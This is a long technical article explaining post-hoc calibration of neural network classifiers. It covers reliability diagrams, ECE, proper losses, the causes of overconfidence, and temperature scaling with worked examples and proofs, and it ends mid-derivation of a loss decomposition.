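# Post-hoc calibration of neural network classifiers: correcting confidence without retraining

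## What does it mean for a classifier's confidence to be wrong?

Post-hoc calibration corrects the probabilities that a trained classifier reports, without changing the classifier itself. A classifier, often a neural network with a very large number of adjustable weights, sorts inputs such as photographs, X-rays or bank transactions into a fixed set of classes. It outputs a probability along with each class, and people and other programs act on that probability. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) give the example of a medical system that sends images with low-confidence predictions to a physician and lets the rest through. If the network reports 95% confidence for the predictions that skip review, but only 80% of them are right, then one in five of those images is mislabeled, when the staff expected one in twenty.

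### From an input to a confidence

For an input x and K possible classes, the network computes K raw scores z₁, …, z_K, one per class. These are the logits. They can be any real numbers, so a further function, the softmax, converts them into probabilities that sum to one:

$$\pi_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

The network predicts the class with the largest logit. Because the exponential function is increasing, this class also has the largest probability, which is the network's confidence. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. Adding 10 to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same number, so the probabilities stay the same. Doubling every logit doubles the gaps, which pushes the largest probability towards one.

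With two classes and logits of 2.94 and 0, the exponentials are about 19 and 1, so the confidence is 19/20, or 95%. Suppose a two-class network makes 100 predictions on new inputs, always with a gap of 2.94 between its logits, and 80 of the predictions are right. Its confidence is 95% but its accuracy is 80%, so the logits are too far apart for its actual success rate. These numbers are invented, but real networks have come close to them. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) cites a network with an average confidence of 87% and an accuracy of 72%, also a 15-point gap, on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in 100 classes.

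### Calibrated probabilities

A classifier is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. The weaker form of this requirement concerns the predicted class only. Write Ŷ for the predicted class, P̂ for the confidence and Y for the true class. Top-class calibration then means

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p,$$

so that of 100 predictions made at 80%, about 80 are right. Full calibration extends the demand to the whole probability vector. Among all inputs that receive the vector (p₁, …, p_K), class k must occur with frequency p_k, for every k. Suppose a network outputs 60% cat, 30% dog and 10% fox for each picture in a large batch, and the batch in fact contains 60% cats, 10% dogs and 30% foxes. Top-class calibration holds for this batch and full calibration fails, which matters to anyone who acts on the second-likeliest class.

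A classifier is overconfident at level p if its predictions at that level are right less often than p, and underconfident if they are right more often. The same classifier can be overconfident at one level and underconfident at another. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a large benchmark of calibration methods, describes a model that gives 60% where the true frequency is 50% and 90% where it is 99%. A classifier can also be perfectly calibrated and still useless, as when it always answers 50% in a two-class problem with equally common classes.

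### The reliability diagram and the expected calibration error

To draw a reliability diagram, one sorts predictions with known true labels into M bins by confidence and computes the average confidence and the accuracy in each bin. Each bin becomes a dot, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. For a calibrated classifier, the dots lie on the diagonal, apart from sampling noise. Dots below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and dots above it indicate underconfidence. The 100 invented predictions all fall into one bin, which gives a single dot at confidence 0.95 and accuracy 0.80. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) points out that a plain reliability diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds. A large gap may therefore come from only a handful of inputs.

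The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number by weighting each gap with the bin's share of the predictions:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here n is the number of predictions, B_m is the set of predictions in bin m, and acc and conf are that bin's accuracy and average confidence. For the invented case, the sum has one term, (100/100) × |0.80 − 0.95| = 0.15. If 60 of the predictions had 95% confidence and 48 were right, and the other 40 had 70% confidence and 30 were right, the gaps would be 0.15 and 0.05 and the ECE would be 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. The classifier is underconfident in the second bin, but the absolute value removes the sign, so ECE gives the size of the miscalibration but not its direction. ECE also depends on the bins. Guo and colleagues used bins of equal width,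 while Minderer and colleagues used 100 bins with equal numbers of predictions, so figures from different papers are only roughly comparable. ECE has other weaknesses as a measure for evaluating calibration methods.

### Log loss, the Brier score and proper losses

A loss assigns a number to each prediction, whereas the ECE needs a whole batch. Log loss, also called cross-entropy or negative log-likelihood, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the true class. With two classes, a prediction made at 95% confidence has a log loss of −ln 0.95, about 0.05, if it is right and −ln 0.05, about 3.00, if it is wrong.

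The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true label, written as a vector with a one for the true class and zeros elsewhere. For the same two predictions, it is 0.005 and 1.805. The Brier score is at most 2, whereas log loss has no upper limit.

Both are proper losses, meaning their expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. Some plausible losses are not proper, such as the absolute difference between the reported probability q and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). If an event has an 80% chance, the expected loss is 0.8(1 − q) + 0.2q = 0.8 − 0.6q. This is lowest at q = 1, so the forecaster does best by reporting 100% instead of 80%.

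### Three sets of data and a frozen network

Post-hoc calibration needs labelled examples that were not used to train the network. Practitioners usually divide the data into a training set to learn the weights, a calibration set to fit the correction, and a test set used only to measure the result. Minderer and colleagues fitted the correction on 20% of the validation images from ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, and measured calibration on the other 80%. Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, split the validation images in half.

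The training set is a poor place to fit a correction, because a large network classifies nearly all of it correctly and high confidence looks justified there. In *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) found an extreme case in small networks trained with the Muon optimiser, whose ECE fell almost to zero on the training data while they were severely overconfident on test data.

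Suppose f(x) is the network's probability vector and g is the correction, or calibration map. Post-hoc calibration freezes the weights of f, chooses g to lower a loss (usually log loss) on the calibration set, and then outputs g(f(x)) instead of f(x). If the logits are available, g can take them as input instead. Because g needs only the network's outputs, the procedure also works when the model's internals are inaccessible. Berta and colleagues explain that g has to come from a restricted family of functions because calibration sets are typically small. A very flexible map would itself overfit. The procedure also assumes that the calibration data resemble the data the model will be used on.

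### Why networks become overconfident

Training normally minimises log loss. Because log loss is proper, a network that reached the minimum of the loss with unlimited data would report true probabilities, as Minderer and colleagues note. This guarantee does not cover networks trained on a finite dataset.

If the same two-class network classifies 100 training examples correctly, each with a logit gap of 2.94, its average log loss is 0.051. Doubling every logit changes no prediction, but it raises the confidence to 99.7% and cuts the loss to 0.003. The loss never reaches zero, so training can always reduce it further by making the logits larger. On new data where 20 of every 100 predictions are wrong, the same doubling raises the loss on each mistake from 3.00 to 5.89 and the average log loss from 0.64 to 1.18.

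Guo and colleagues proposed this explanation, and one of their training curves fits it well. They trained a 110-layer ResNet, an image network, on CIFAR-100 and tracked its error and log loss on test images. Both dropped at epoch 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), when the learning rate fell tenfold. Over the rest of training, the log loss got worse while the error kept improving, from 29% to 27%. Stopping early would have kept the probabilities from getting worse but left the network less accurate. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) describes the same conflict on the training set, where only very confident predictions are calibrated once the network separates the examples well.

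In the same experiments, the ECE grew as networks became deeper or wider, and when training used less weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Increasing weight decay kept improving calibration well past the setting that gave the best accuracy. This pattern suggests that overconfidence comes from having more parameters than the data can determine, though Guo and colleagues did not claim to have shown causation.

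Bai and colleagues proved that this cannot be the whole story. They studied logistic regression, a model with one weight per input variable that gives class 1 the probability σ(w·x), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). The conditions were as favourable as one could wish. The data came from exactly such a model, with true weights w*, and the number of examples n was much larger than the number of weights d. Even so, at every stated probability p above 0.5 the true frequency lies below p, by an amount of order d/n. Ten times as much data for the same number of weights shrinks the gap about tenfold and leaves its sign alone. Their expression for the gap explains why:

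$$\Delta_p = p - \mathbb{E}_Z\!\left[\sigma\!\left(\frac{\lVert w^*\rVert}{\lVert \hat w\rVert}\cos\theta\;\sigma^{-1}(p) + \sin\theta\,\lVert w^*\rVert\, Z\right)\right]$$

Here ŵ is the fitted weight vector, θ is the angle between it and w*, and Z is a standard normal variable. A perfect fit has θ = 0 and equal lengths, so the expectation is p and there is no gap. With finite data, the direction of ŵ differs slightly from that of w*. The cosine then shrinks the first term, and the random term spreads the input to σ over a range where the curve flattens towards one, which lowers the average. Both effects pull the true frequency below p unless ŵ is short enough to compensate, which is also why penalizing large weights generally helps.

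The theorem covers regression without such a penalty, with normally distributed inputs and with n and d growing in proportion. If d stays fixed while n grows, overconfidence and underconfidence are about equally likely under classical theory. Bai and colleagues also constructed a replacement for σ that makes the fitted model underconfident at some confidence levels. Overconfidence is therefore not inevitable, but the theorem shows that a correct model with plenty of data can still be overconfident simply because its weights are estimated. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, add that in later theoretical work on logistic regression, calibration does not steadily improve or worsen as parameters are added.

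Wang (2023), in *Calibration in Deep Learning*, names noisy labels and unequal class sizes as further causes of miscalibration. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) cites work that attributes overconfidence on inputs far from the training data to the piecewise-linear functions inside most modern networks.

### From Cox to Guo

The idea of rescaling probabilities is older than modern neural networks. Mattei and Loureiro trace it to the statistician David Cox, who used it to test binary forecasts in 1958. Cox multiplied the log-odds of every forecast by a single number, β, and looked for the β that best fit the outcomes. Calibrated forecasts should give a β of one, while a β between zero and one means, in Cox's words, that the "probabilities vary too much". Medical researchers still use the test and its variants.

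Support vector machines, then a leading type of classifier, output a score that is not a probability. Platt (1999) trained the machine as usual, then fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve with two parameters, to map its scores to probabilities. Bianca Zadrozny and Charles Elkan followed in 2001 with histogram binning, which groups scores into bins and replaces each score with the frequency of the positive class in its bin. In 2002 they applied isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases.

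Neural networks did not seem to need post-hoc calibration. In *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005) found that they were already well calibrated, whereas naive Bayes, which treats input variables as independent, pushed probabilities towards 0 and 1. The evidence was broad for its time. In a conference poster of the same title, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2005) reported on seven learning algorithms and seven test problems, with 2,000 models for each problem.

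Twelve years later, Guo and colleagues found the opposite for deep networks. On CIFAR-100, a five-layer network of 1990s design had average confidence close to its accuracy. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was far above its accuracy. They also compared the available corrections and favoured temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a single number.

### Newer architectures

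Minderer and colleagues tested 180 image models from 16 families and found that the trend in the 2017 paper, where calibration got worse as networks improved, no longer held. Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers, which don't use the sliding filters of convolutional networks, were among the most accurate and best calibrated models. Within most families, larger models were more accurate but slightly worse calibrated. The amount of pretraining data had little effect on calibration. After temperature scaling, one network's ECE stayed between 0.018 and 0.019 whether it was pretrained on 1.3 million images or 300 million. Minderer and colleagues suspected that architecture explained the differences in calibration, and they expected further gains in accuracy to keep improving calibration.

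That expectation has not held up. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, measured three more recent designs, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, on ImageNet. ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of the images correctly with an ECE of 0.094, against 81.8% and 0.038 for an older Vision Transformer. The newer models were underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their probabilities implied. Their training combines massive pretraining with strong regularisation (measures against overfitting). Since more weight decay reduced overconfidence in the 2017 experiments, regularisation is a plausible reason for the shift to underconfidence, but comparing finished models cannot isolate its effect.

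In 2026, Hao and colleagues reported a test ECE of 0.26 for a large EVA-02 model on ImageNet, which temperature scaling reduced to 0.03. Models of this type classify roughly 90% of ImageNet images correctly. A bin's average confidence can exceed its accuracy by no more than its error rate, so overconfidence can account for at most about 0.10 of the 0.26, and the rest must be underconfidence.

Calibration rankings from ImageNet do not carry over to other kinds of data. Hekler and colleagues found that convolutional networks were consistently better calibrated than transformers on four biomedical image datasets, regardless of generation. In *MVC-Bench* (2026), which covers medical models that link images with text, the larger of two networks was slightly more accurate on retinal images (68.3% against 67.9%) but had a higher ECE (5.8 points against 4.4).

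Tabular data often needs less correction. Berta and colleagues compared uncorrected predictions with calibration maps in their benchmark. On two-class problems with classical tabular models, the uncorrected predictions outperformed about half of the maps, compared with fewer than a fifth in computer vision. *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (2026) examined models that take labelled examples as part of their input and need no separate training for each task. Applied to features from a frozen network, the best of these models reached an ECE of 0.019, against 0.037 for the best classical method. A calibration map may thus have to raise confidence, lower it or leave it nearly unchanged, and neither a network's accuracy nor when it was designed determines which.

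## How does temperature scaling work?

Temperature scaling divides every logit by one positive number T, the temperature, before applying the softmax:

$$\pi_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{e^{z_1/T} + \dots + e^{z_K/T}}$$

At T = 1, the probabilities do not change. A temperature above 1 shrinks the gaps between logits and lowers the confidence, while a temperature below 1 widens the gaps and raises it. Dividing the logits by a positive number keeps them in the same order, so the predicted class does not change. The name comes from statistical physics, where the probability of a state with energy E is proportional to e^(−E/T). In temperature scaling, the negative of the logit takes the place of E. Language models use the same formula to generate text, though a person usually picks the temperature.

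### One prediction at several temperatures

Suppose a network outputs the logits 4, 2 and 1 for three classes.

| T | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.29 |

As T approaches zero, the top class takes all the probability. As T grows without limit, every class approaches 1/K, here one third.

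The same result follows from the probabilities alone. The logarithm of π_k is z_k minus a constant that is the same for every class, and the softmax ignores such constants. One can therefore raise each probability to the power 1/T and renormalise:

$$\pi_k(T) = \frac{\pi_k^{1/T}}{\pi_1^{1/T} + \dots + \pi_K^{1/T}}$$

For T = 2, this means taking square roots. The roots of the three original probabilities are 0.919, 0.338 and 0.205, and dividing each by their sum gives 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14 again. Temperature scaling therefore works even when a model returns only probabilities, not logits.

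Rounding can break this equivalence. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) describes a model that returned probabilities rounded to two decimals and assigned 1.00 to one option in about three quarters of its answers. The other options in those answers have probability 0, and 0 raised to any positive power is still 0, so no temperature can change these probabilities.

With two classes, temperature scaling divides the log-odds of the prediction by T. A confidence p becomes

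$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right),$$

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). This is the rule Cox used in 1958, with his β equal to 1/T.

### Fitting the temperature

The calculations are simpler in terms of b = 1/T, the inverse temperature. For n calibration examples, let z_ik be the logit of class k for example i, let y_i be its true class, and let p_ik(b) be the corrected probability of class k. The average log loss and its slope are

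$$L(b) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\ln\sum_{k} e^{b z_{ik}} - b\,z_{i y_i}\right], \qquad L'(b) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\sum_{k} p_{ik}(b)\,z_{ik} - z_{i y_i}\right].$$

The slope depends on the difference between the average logit expected for the true class under the corrected probabilities and the average logit the true class actually received. Fitting takes four steps.

1. Run the frozen network once over the calibration set and store the logits and true classes.
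2. Choose a range of b wide enough to contain the best value.
3. Compute the slope at the midpoint. If it is positive, b is too large, so keep the lower half of the range. If it is negative, keep the upper half.
4. Repeat step 3 until the range is very narrow, then set T = 1/b.

This procedure of repeated halving is called bisection. It never runs the network again, because every step uses the stored logits.

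The 100 two-class predictions made at 95% confidence, of which 80 are right, have logits of ln 19 (about 2.94) and 0. If q is the corrected confidence, the expected logit of the true class is q × 2.94 and the observed average is 0.80 × 2.94, so the slope is 2.94 × (q − 0.80). At b = 1, q is 0.95 and the slope is 0.44, so b must fall. Bisection over the range 0 to 1 tests b = 0.5 (slope 0.04), 0.25 (−0.36), 0.375 (−0.14) and so on, converging on 0.471.

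This case also has an exact solution. The slope is zero when q = 0.80, which corresponds to log-odds of ln 4, so

$$\frac{\ln 19}{T} = \ln 4, \qquad T = \frac{\ln 19}{\ln 4} \approx 2.12.$$

The corrected confidence is 80%, which reduces the ECE on these predictions from 0.15 to zero and the average log loss from 0.64 to 0.50. On the 110-layer ResNet that Guo and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling cut the test ECE from 0.165 to 0.013 and the log loss from 1.50 to 1.04.

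### Why the search finds the best value

Bisection works because L is convex in b, meaning its slope never decreases as b grows. The slope's rate of change is the variance of the logits under the corrected probabilities, averaged over the calibration examples. This variance is never negative, and it is zero only when all the logits for an example are equal. So if at least one example has unequal logits, the slope strictly increases and can cross zero at most once.

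The slope crosses zero if it is negative at b = 0 and positive for large b. At b = 0, every class has probability 1/K, and the slope is negative if true classes receive above-average logits, as they do for any reasonable classifier. As b grows, the predicted class's probability approaches 1. In the limit, correct predictions add nothing to the slope and each wrong one adds the gap between the top logit and the true class's logit, so a single error in the calibration set makes the slope positive for large enough b.

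Nearly any optimiser will work, because the loss is convex and there is only one unknown. Guo and colleagues reported that a gradient method needed about ten iterations, which took a fraction of a second. However, many implementations search over T instead of b, and the loss is not convex in T. For the 100 predictions, the loss falls to 0.50 at T = 2.12, then climbs towards ln 2 (about 0.69) without reaching it. A convex curve cannot level off like this once it has started to rise.

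The loss still has only one minimum in T, but *Rethinking Early Stopping* reports that L-BFGS, the usual optimiser, sometimes gave worse results because of how it chose its step sizes. The paper's implementation instead runs 30 bisection steps on ln b, over a range from −16 to 16. On tabular data, it matched or improved on the test loss of four existing implementations and ran faster.

### What holds at the best temperature

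Mattei and Loureiro rewrite the slope in a way that explains what the fit achieves:

$$L'(b) = \frac{1}{b}\,\bigl(\text{observed log loss} - \text{expected log loss}\bigr)$$

The expected log loss is the average loss the corrected model would have if its own probabilities were true. For the 100 predictions before correction, it is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 3.00, or about 0.20. The observed loss is 0.64. An observed loss above the expected one means the model is overconfident, and because the slope at b = 1 is positive, the optimiser raises the temperature. At T = 2.12, both losses are 0.50.

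The two losses agree only on average over the calibration set, which is a much weaker condition than calibration at every confidence level. Confidence can still be too high for some groups of predictions and too low for others.

Guo and colleagues also derived temperature scaling by maximizing entropy, a measure of how spread out probabilities are. They looked for the valid probabilities with the highest total entropy across the calibration examples, requiring only that the expected logit of the true class match the observed one on average. The unique solution is a softmax with the same temperature for every example. In this sense, the fitted map assumes as little as possible beyond that average.

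### What a higher temperature does to each prediction

The entropy of a probability vector π is −Σ π_k ln π_k. It is zero when one class has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, ln K, when all K classes are equally likely. For the logits 4, 2 and 1, raising the temperature T from 1 to 2 increases the entropy from 0.52 to 0.91. The maximum for three classes is 1.10.

Dabah and Tirer (2024) proved in *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* that raising the temperature never lowers the entropy of a prediction. Mattei and Loureiro give a shorter proof, using the fact that the derivative of the entropy with respect to b is −b times the variance of the logits. They also show that the result is not specific to entropy. As the temperature rises, the largest probability never increases, and neither does the sum of the two largest, the three largest and so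 on. In the example, the largest probability falls from 0.84 to 0.63, and the sum of the two largest falls from 0.96 to 0.86.

In a two-class model, a temperature above 1 moves each prediction closer to 50%, but it can move the average of many predictions further from 50%. Suppose a model gives class 1 probabilities of 70%, 70% and 10% on three inputs, which average 50%. At T = 2, they become about 60%, 60% and 25%, and the average drops to about 49%. Anyone who uses average probabilities to estimate how common each class is should check them again after scaling.

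There are many ways to make a prediction less certain, and temperature scaling is the one that changes it least. Mattei and Loureiro show this using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ q_k ln(q_k/π_k), which measures how far a new distribution q is from the original π. Suppose q must have a given entropy h. Minimising the divergence is then the same as maximising Σ q_k ln π_k, because the remaining part of the divergence is fixed at −h. With a multiplier T for the entropy condition and another, μ, for the condition that probabilities sum to one, setting the derivative to zero gives

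$$\ln \pi_k - T(\ln q_k + 1) + \mu = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q_k \propto \pi_k^{1/T}.$$

The multiplier for the entropy condition is the temperature. In one example, the original distribution is (0.01, 0.09, 0.90) and the required entropy is 0.9. The closest distribution has b ≈ 0.37, which corresponds to a temperature of about 2.7, and gives the top class a probability of 62%. The theorem requires a single most likely class and no zero probabilities. A different measure of distance would generally give a different answer.

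The theorem applies to one input at a time and assumes the required entropy is known. In practice, the same temperature is used for all inputs, so it cannot be adjusted for the predictions that deserve less confidence. Joy, Pinto and colleagues (2022) point out in *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* that it typically lowers confidence on right and wrong predictions alike. Among the 100 predictions, log loss falls from 3.00 to 1.61 for each wrong one but rises from 0.05 to 0.22 for each right one.

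When a model is very overconfident, the fitted temperature can be high enough to make the probabilities nearly equal. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), a language model answered medical questions and stated a confidence between 0.5 and 1 with each answer. The best temperature was about 47.9, which reduces a confidence of 0.99 to 0.52. Scaling moved all the stated values into the range from 0.50 to 0.62 but did not change the ranking of the answers by confidence.

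### When the calibration set contains no errors

If the network classifies every calibration example correctly, the loss L keeps falling as the inverse temperature b grows, so the best temperature is zero and the corrected confidence is 100% on every input. This would be right for a network that never makes mistakes. Mattei and Loureiro think it is more likely that the calibration set was too small, in which case temperature scaling makes an imperfect network more overconfident. A network with 95% accuracy has a 36% chance of making no errors on 20 random examples. After such a fit, any mistake on new data would have an infinite log loss.

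One remedy is to require T to be at least 1, so that the map never raises confidence. But the map then cannot correct underconfidence, which is the main problem with some recent image networks.

*Rethinking Early Stopping* instead mixes the corrected probabilities with a small amount of the uniform distribution:

$$\frac{N}{N+1}\,\pi_k(T) + \frac{1}{N+1}\cdot\frac{1}{K}$$

Here N is the size of the calibration set. With 20 examples and two classes, confidence cannot exceed 97.6%, whatever the temperature. This limit rises as N grows. The smoothing slightly improved log loss in the paper's tabular experiments.

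*Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) describes such precautions in a family of models that choose among given options. It fits one temperature on all calibration questions, then a further one, limited to between 0.5 and 5, for each question type with at least ten examples. Where human annotators disagree, it uses the full distribution of their answers rather than a single label as the target, because treating a disputed answer as certain could make high confidence look better justified than it is.

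### Matching confidence to accuracy instead

The usual way to choose T is to minimize log loss, but Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2023), in *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks*, choose the temperature at which average confidence on the calibration set equals accuracy. Average confidence falls steadily from 1 towards 1/K as T rises, so exactly one temperature matches any accuracy between those values, and bisection finds it. For the 100 predictions, this rule again gives T = 2.12, because they all have the same confidence. Like log loss, it drives T to zero if the calibration set contains no errors.

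The two rules differ when confidence varies. With two classes, let g_i be the logit gap of prediction i, c_i its corrected confidence, and a_i equal to 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then the conditions are

$$\text{log loss: } \sum_i g_i\,(c_i - a_i) = 0, \qquad \text{expectation consistency: } \sum_i (c_i - a_i) = 0.$$

Log loss gives more weight to predictions with large gaps, the ones the network was most confident about. The earlier two-bin example, with 60 predictions at 95% confidence and 40 at 70%, shows the difference.

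| Rule | T | Confidence, first group (80% right) | Confidence, second group (75% right) | Average (78% right) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 | 95% | 70% | 85% | 0.11 |
| Log loss | 1.88 | 83% | 61% | 74% | 0.07 |
| Expectation consistency | 1.51 | 88% | 64% | 78% | 0.09 |

Minimising log loss nearly corrects the confident group's calibration at the expense of the other group's. Expectation consistency matches average confidence to average accuracy, but only because one group's overconfidence cancels the other's underconfidence. In this case, it also leaves a larger ECE than minimising log loss does.

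On real networks, the choice between log loss and expectation consistency has made little difference. Clarté and colleagues compared the two rules on eight combinations of network and image dataset and found similar temperatures. For a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, for example, the temperatures were 1.73 and 1.79, and the ECE fell from 0.14 to 0.026 with log loss and to 0.022 with expectation consistency. Across all eight combinations, expectation consistency never gave a worse ECE than log loss, but its advantage was at most 0.005.

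Larger differences appeared when the labels of some classes, about 10% of the examples, were replaced with random ones in the validation and test data but not in the training data. Expectation consistency then gave a lower temperature than minimising log loss in all eight cases and a lower ECE in six. With a 20-layer ResNet on photographs of house numbers, minimising log loss raised the ECE from 0.083 to 0.107, while expectation consistency lowered it to 0.075. The difference probably comes from the weights in the two conditions. Random labels produce many errors on predictions with large logit gaps, and log loss gives those errors the most weight.

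Clarté and colleagues also studied logistic regression on artificial data, where they could calculate the outcome exactly. Expectation consistency had the lower ECE in every setting. The difference was only about 0.0001 when a logistic curve had generated the labels, and it grew when the true probabilities followed a straight line or a step. They attribute this to the fact that minimising log loss amounts to fitting a softmax model by maximum likelihood, which works best when the labels come from such a model.

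Measuring success by ECE somewhat favours expectation consistency, because ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, and the rule closes that gap on the calibration set. Expectation consistency is best suited to uses where the average itself matters. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) uses average confidence as an estimate of accuracy and fits a separate temperature for each predicted class so that the two agree within every class. *Improving the Finite Sample Estimation of Average Treatment Effects* (2024) applies both rules to estimated probabilities of receiving a treatment.

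Another option is to choose the temperature that minimises the ECE directly, which Dabah and Tirer list among the popular choices. Clarté and colleagues found that, for one network on CIFAR-10, neither of the two rules gave a temperature close to the one with the lowest ECE. They still advise against minimising the ECE, because it is not a proper loss and can be zero even for a useless model.

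## Why does accuracy stay the same when confidence changes?

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number, which preserves their order, including any ties. The predicted class therefore never changes, and accuracy on any test set is the same as the original network's. Top-five accuracy, which counts a prediction as right if the true class is among the five most likely, also stays the same.

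The argument holds however T was chosen. A temperature fitted on bad data gives bad probabilities but does not change the predictions. T can even differ between inputs, as long as all the logits for one input are divided by the same T.

### The only linear map that keeps every prediction

A more flexible version of temperature scaling replaces the division with a general linear map Wz + b, where W is a K × K matrix and b is a vector of K constants. This map can change predictions. For example, if W is the identity and b adds 1 to the second class only, the logits (2, 1.5) become (2, 2.5) and the prediction switches from class 1 to class 2.

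Mattei and Loureiro proved that every linear map that keeps all predictions is temperature scaling in disguise. Let argmax(z) be the set of classes with the largest logit, including ties. If argmax(Wz + b) = argmax(z) for every possible z, then there are numbers β > 0 and γ and a vector α such that

$$W\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b} = \beta\,\mathbf{z} + (\alpha_1 z_1 + \dots + \alpha_K z_K + \gamma)\,\mathbf{1},$$

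where **1** is the vector of ones. The last term adds the same number to every logit, and the softmax ignores such additions. What remains is βz, which is temperature scaling with T = 1/β.

The proof feeds the map a few simple inputs. For three or more classes it goes as follows.

1. At z = 0, all classes tie, so they must also tie in the output, which is b. All entries of b are therefore equal and cannot affect the argmax.
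2. Take three classes i, j and k. Setting their logits to 1 and the rest to 0 makes i and k tie, so w_ii + w_ij + w_ik = w_ki + w_kj + w_kk. Setting only the logits of i and k to 1 gives w_ii + w_ik = w_ki + w_kk. Subtracting the two equations leaves w_ij = w_kj. In each column j, then, all entries off the diagonal have a common value, α_j.
3. With all logits equal to 1, every class ties again. This forces w_ii − α_i to be the same for every i, and that common value is β.
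4. With only the first logit equal to 1, class 1 must win alone, which requires β > 0.

The theorem requires the predictions to stay the same for every possible logit vector. On a particular test set, another linear map might leave every prediction unchanged by chance.

Some calibration maps are linear in the log-probabilities instead of the logits. Mattei and Loureiro state the same result for these maps, but it holds only with three or more classes. A two-class counterexample replaces π₁ and π₂ by (2π₁)² and 2π₂, then rescales them to sum to one. This map is linear in the log-probabilities, leaves a 50% prediction unchanged and never changes the predicted class. Yet it turns a 90% prediction for class 1 into 94% and a 90% prediction for class 2 into 98%, and no single temperature does both. The proof fails for two classes because it needs inputs such as (1, 1), which no pair of log-probabilities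 can equal.

### Nonlinear maps that keep the order

A more flexible map that still keeps every prediction must therefore be nonlinear in the logits. One option is to average the temperature-scaled probabilities, the original probabilities and the uniform distribution, using fixed non-negative weights. The first two rank the classes in the same order, and the uniform distribution gives every class the same probability, so the average keeps that order unless all the weight is on the uniform distribution.

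Rahimi, Shaban and colleagues (2020), in *Intra Order-Preserving Functions for Calibration of Multi-Class Neural Networks*, described all continuous maps that keep the complete order of the logits, ties included. Sort the logits from largest to smallest, as y₁ ≥ y₂ ≥ … ≥ y_K. Then choose numbers w₁, …, w_K and set the new logit in position i to

$$w_i + w_{i+1} + \dots + w_K.$$

The last step returns the new logits to their original classes. Here w_i, for i below K, is the new gap between positions i and i + 1. It must be positive where the original logits at those positions differ and zero where they tie, while w_K can take any value. The gaps can depend continuously on all the logits. Every continuous order-preserving map has this form.

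One way to learn an order-preserving map is to multiply each gap between neighboring sorted logits by a positive number that a small neural network computes from the logits. If the multipliers are the same for every gap and every input, the result is temperature scaling. Unequal multipliers can produce probabilities that temperature scaling cannot. For example, the logits 4, 2 and 1 have gaps of 2 and 1. Halving only the upper gap gives the logits 3, 2 and 1 and the probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Temperature scaling with T = 2 halves both gaps and gives 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14.

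A simpler version applies the same increasing function to every logit. Across 14 combinations of network and image dataset, it reduced the ECE to an average of 27% of its original value, compared with 42% for temperature scaling. An unconstrained network used as the calibration map reduced the ECE only to 66% and lowered accuracy by as much as 33 percentage points.

In image segmentation, a network classifies every pixel, so changed predictions alter the segmented image. In *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation*, Kirscher, Kahl and colleagues (2026) show a brain scan in which calibration moved the predicted boundary of a tumour. They found the same limit on linear maps and avoided it with class-conditional ones, which can preserve either the predicted class or the whole order of the classes while remaining more flexible than a single temperature.

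### Splitting the loss in two

Accuracy stays the same because temperature scaling preserves the order of the classes, and accuracy depends only on which class is ranked first. A proper loss such as log loss evaluates the whole probability vector, so temperature scaling does change it. But no calibration map can reduce one part of that loss.

Let f(X) be the network's probability vector for a random input X, and let C be the vector of true class frequencies among all inputs that receive that same probability vector. A calibrated network has f(X) = C. Write ℓ(p, q) for the expected loss of reporting p when the true probabilities are q. Among inputs with the same prediction p, class k occurs with frequency C_k, so their average loss is ℓ(p, C). Adding and subtracting ℓ(C, C) gives

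$$\mathbb{E}\,[\ell(f(X), Y)] \;=\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,[\ell(f(X), C) - \ell(C, C)]}_{\text{calibration error}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,[\ell(C, C)]}_{\text{refinement error}}.$$

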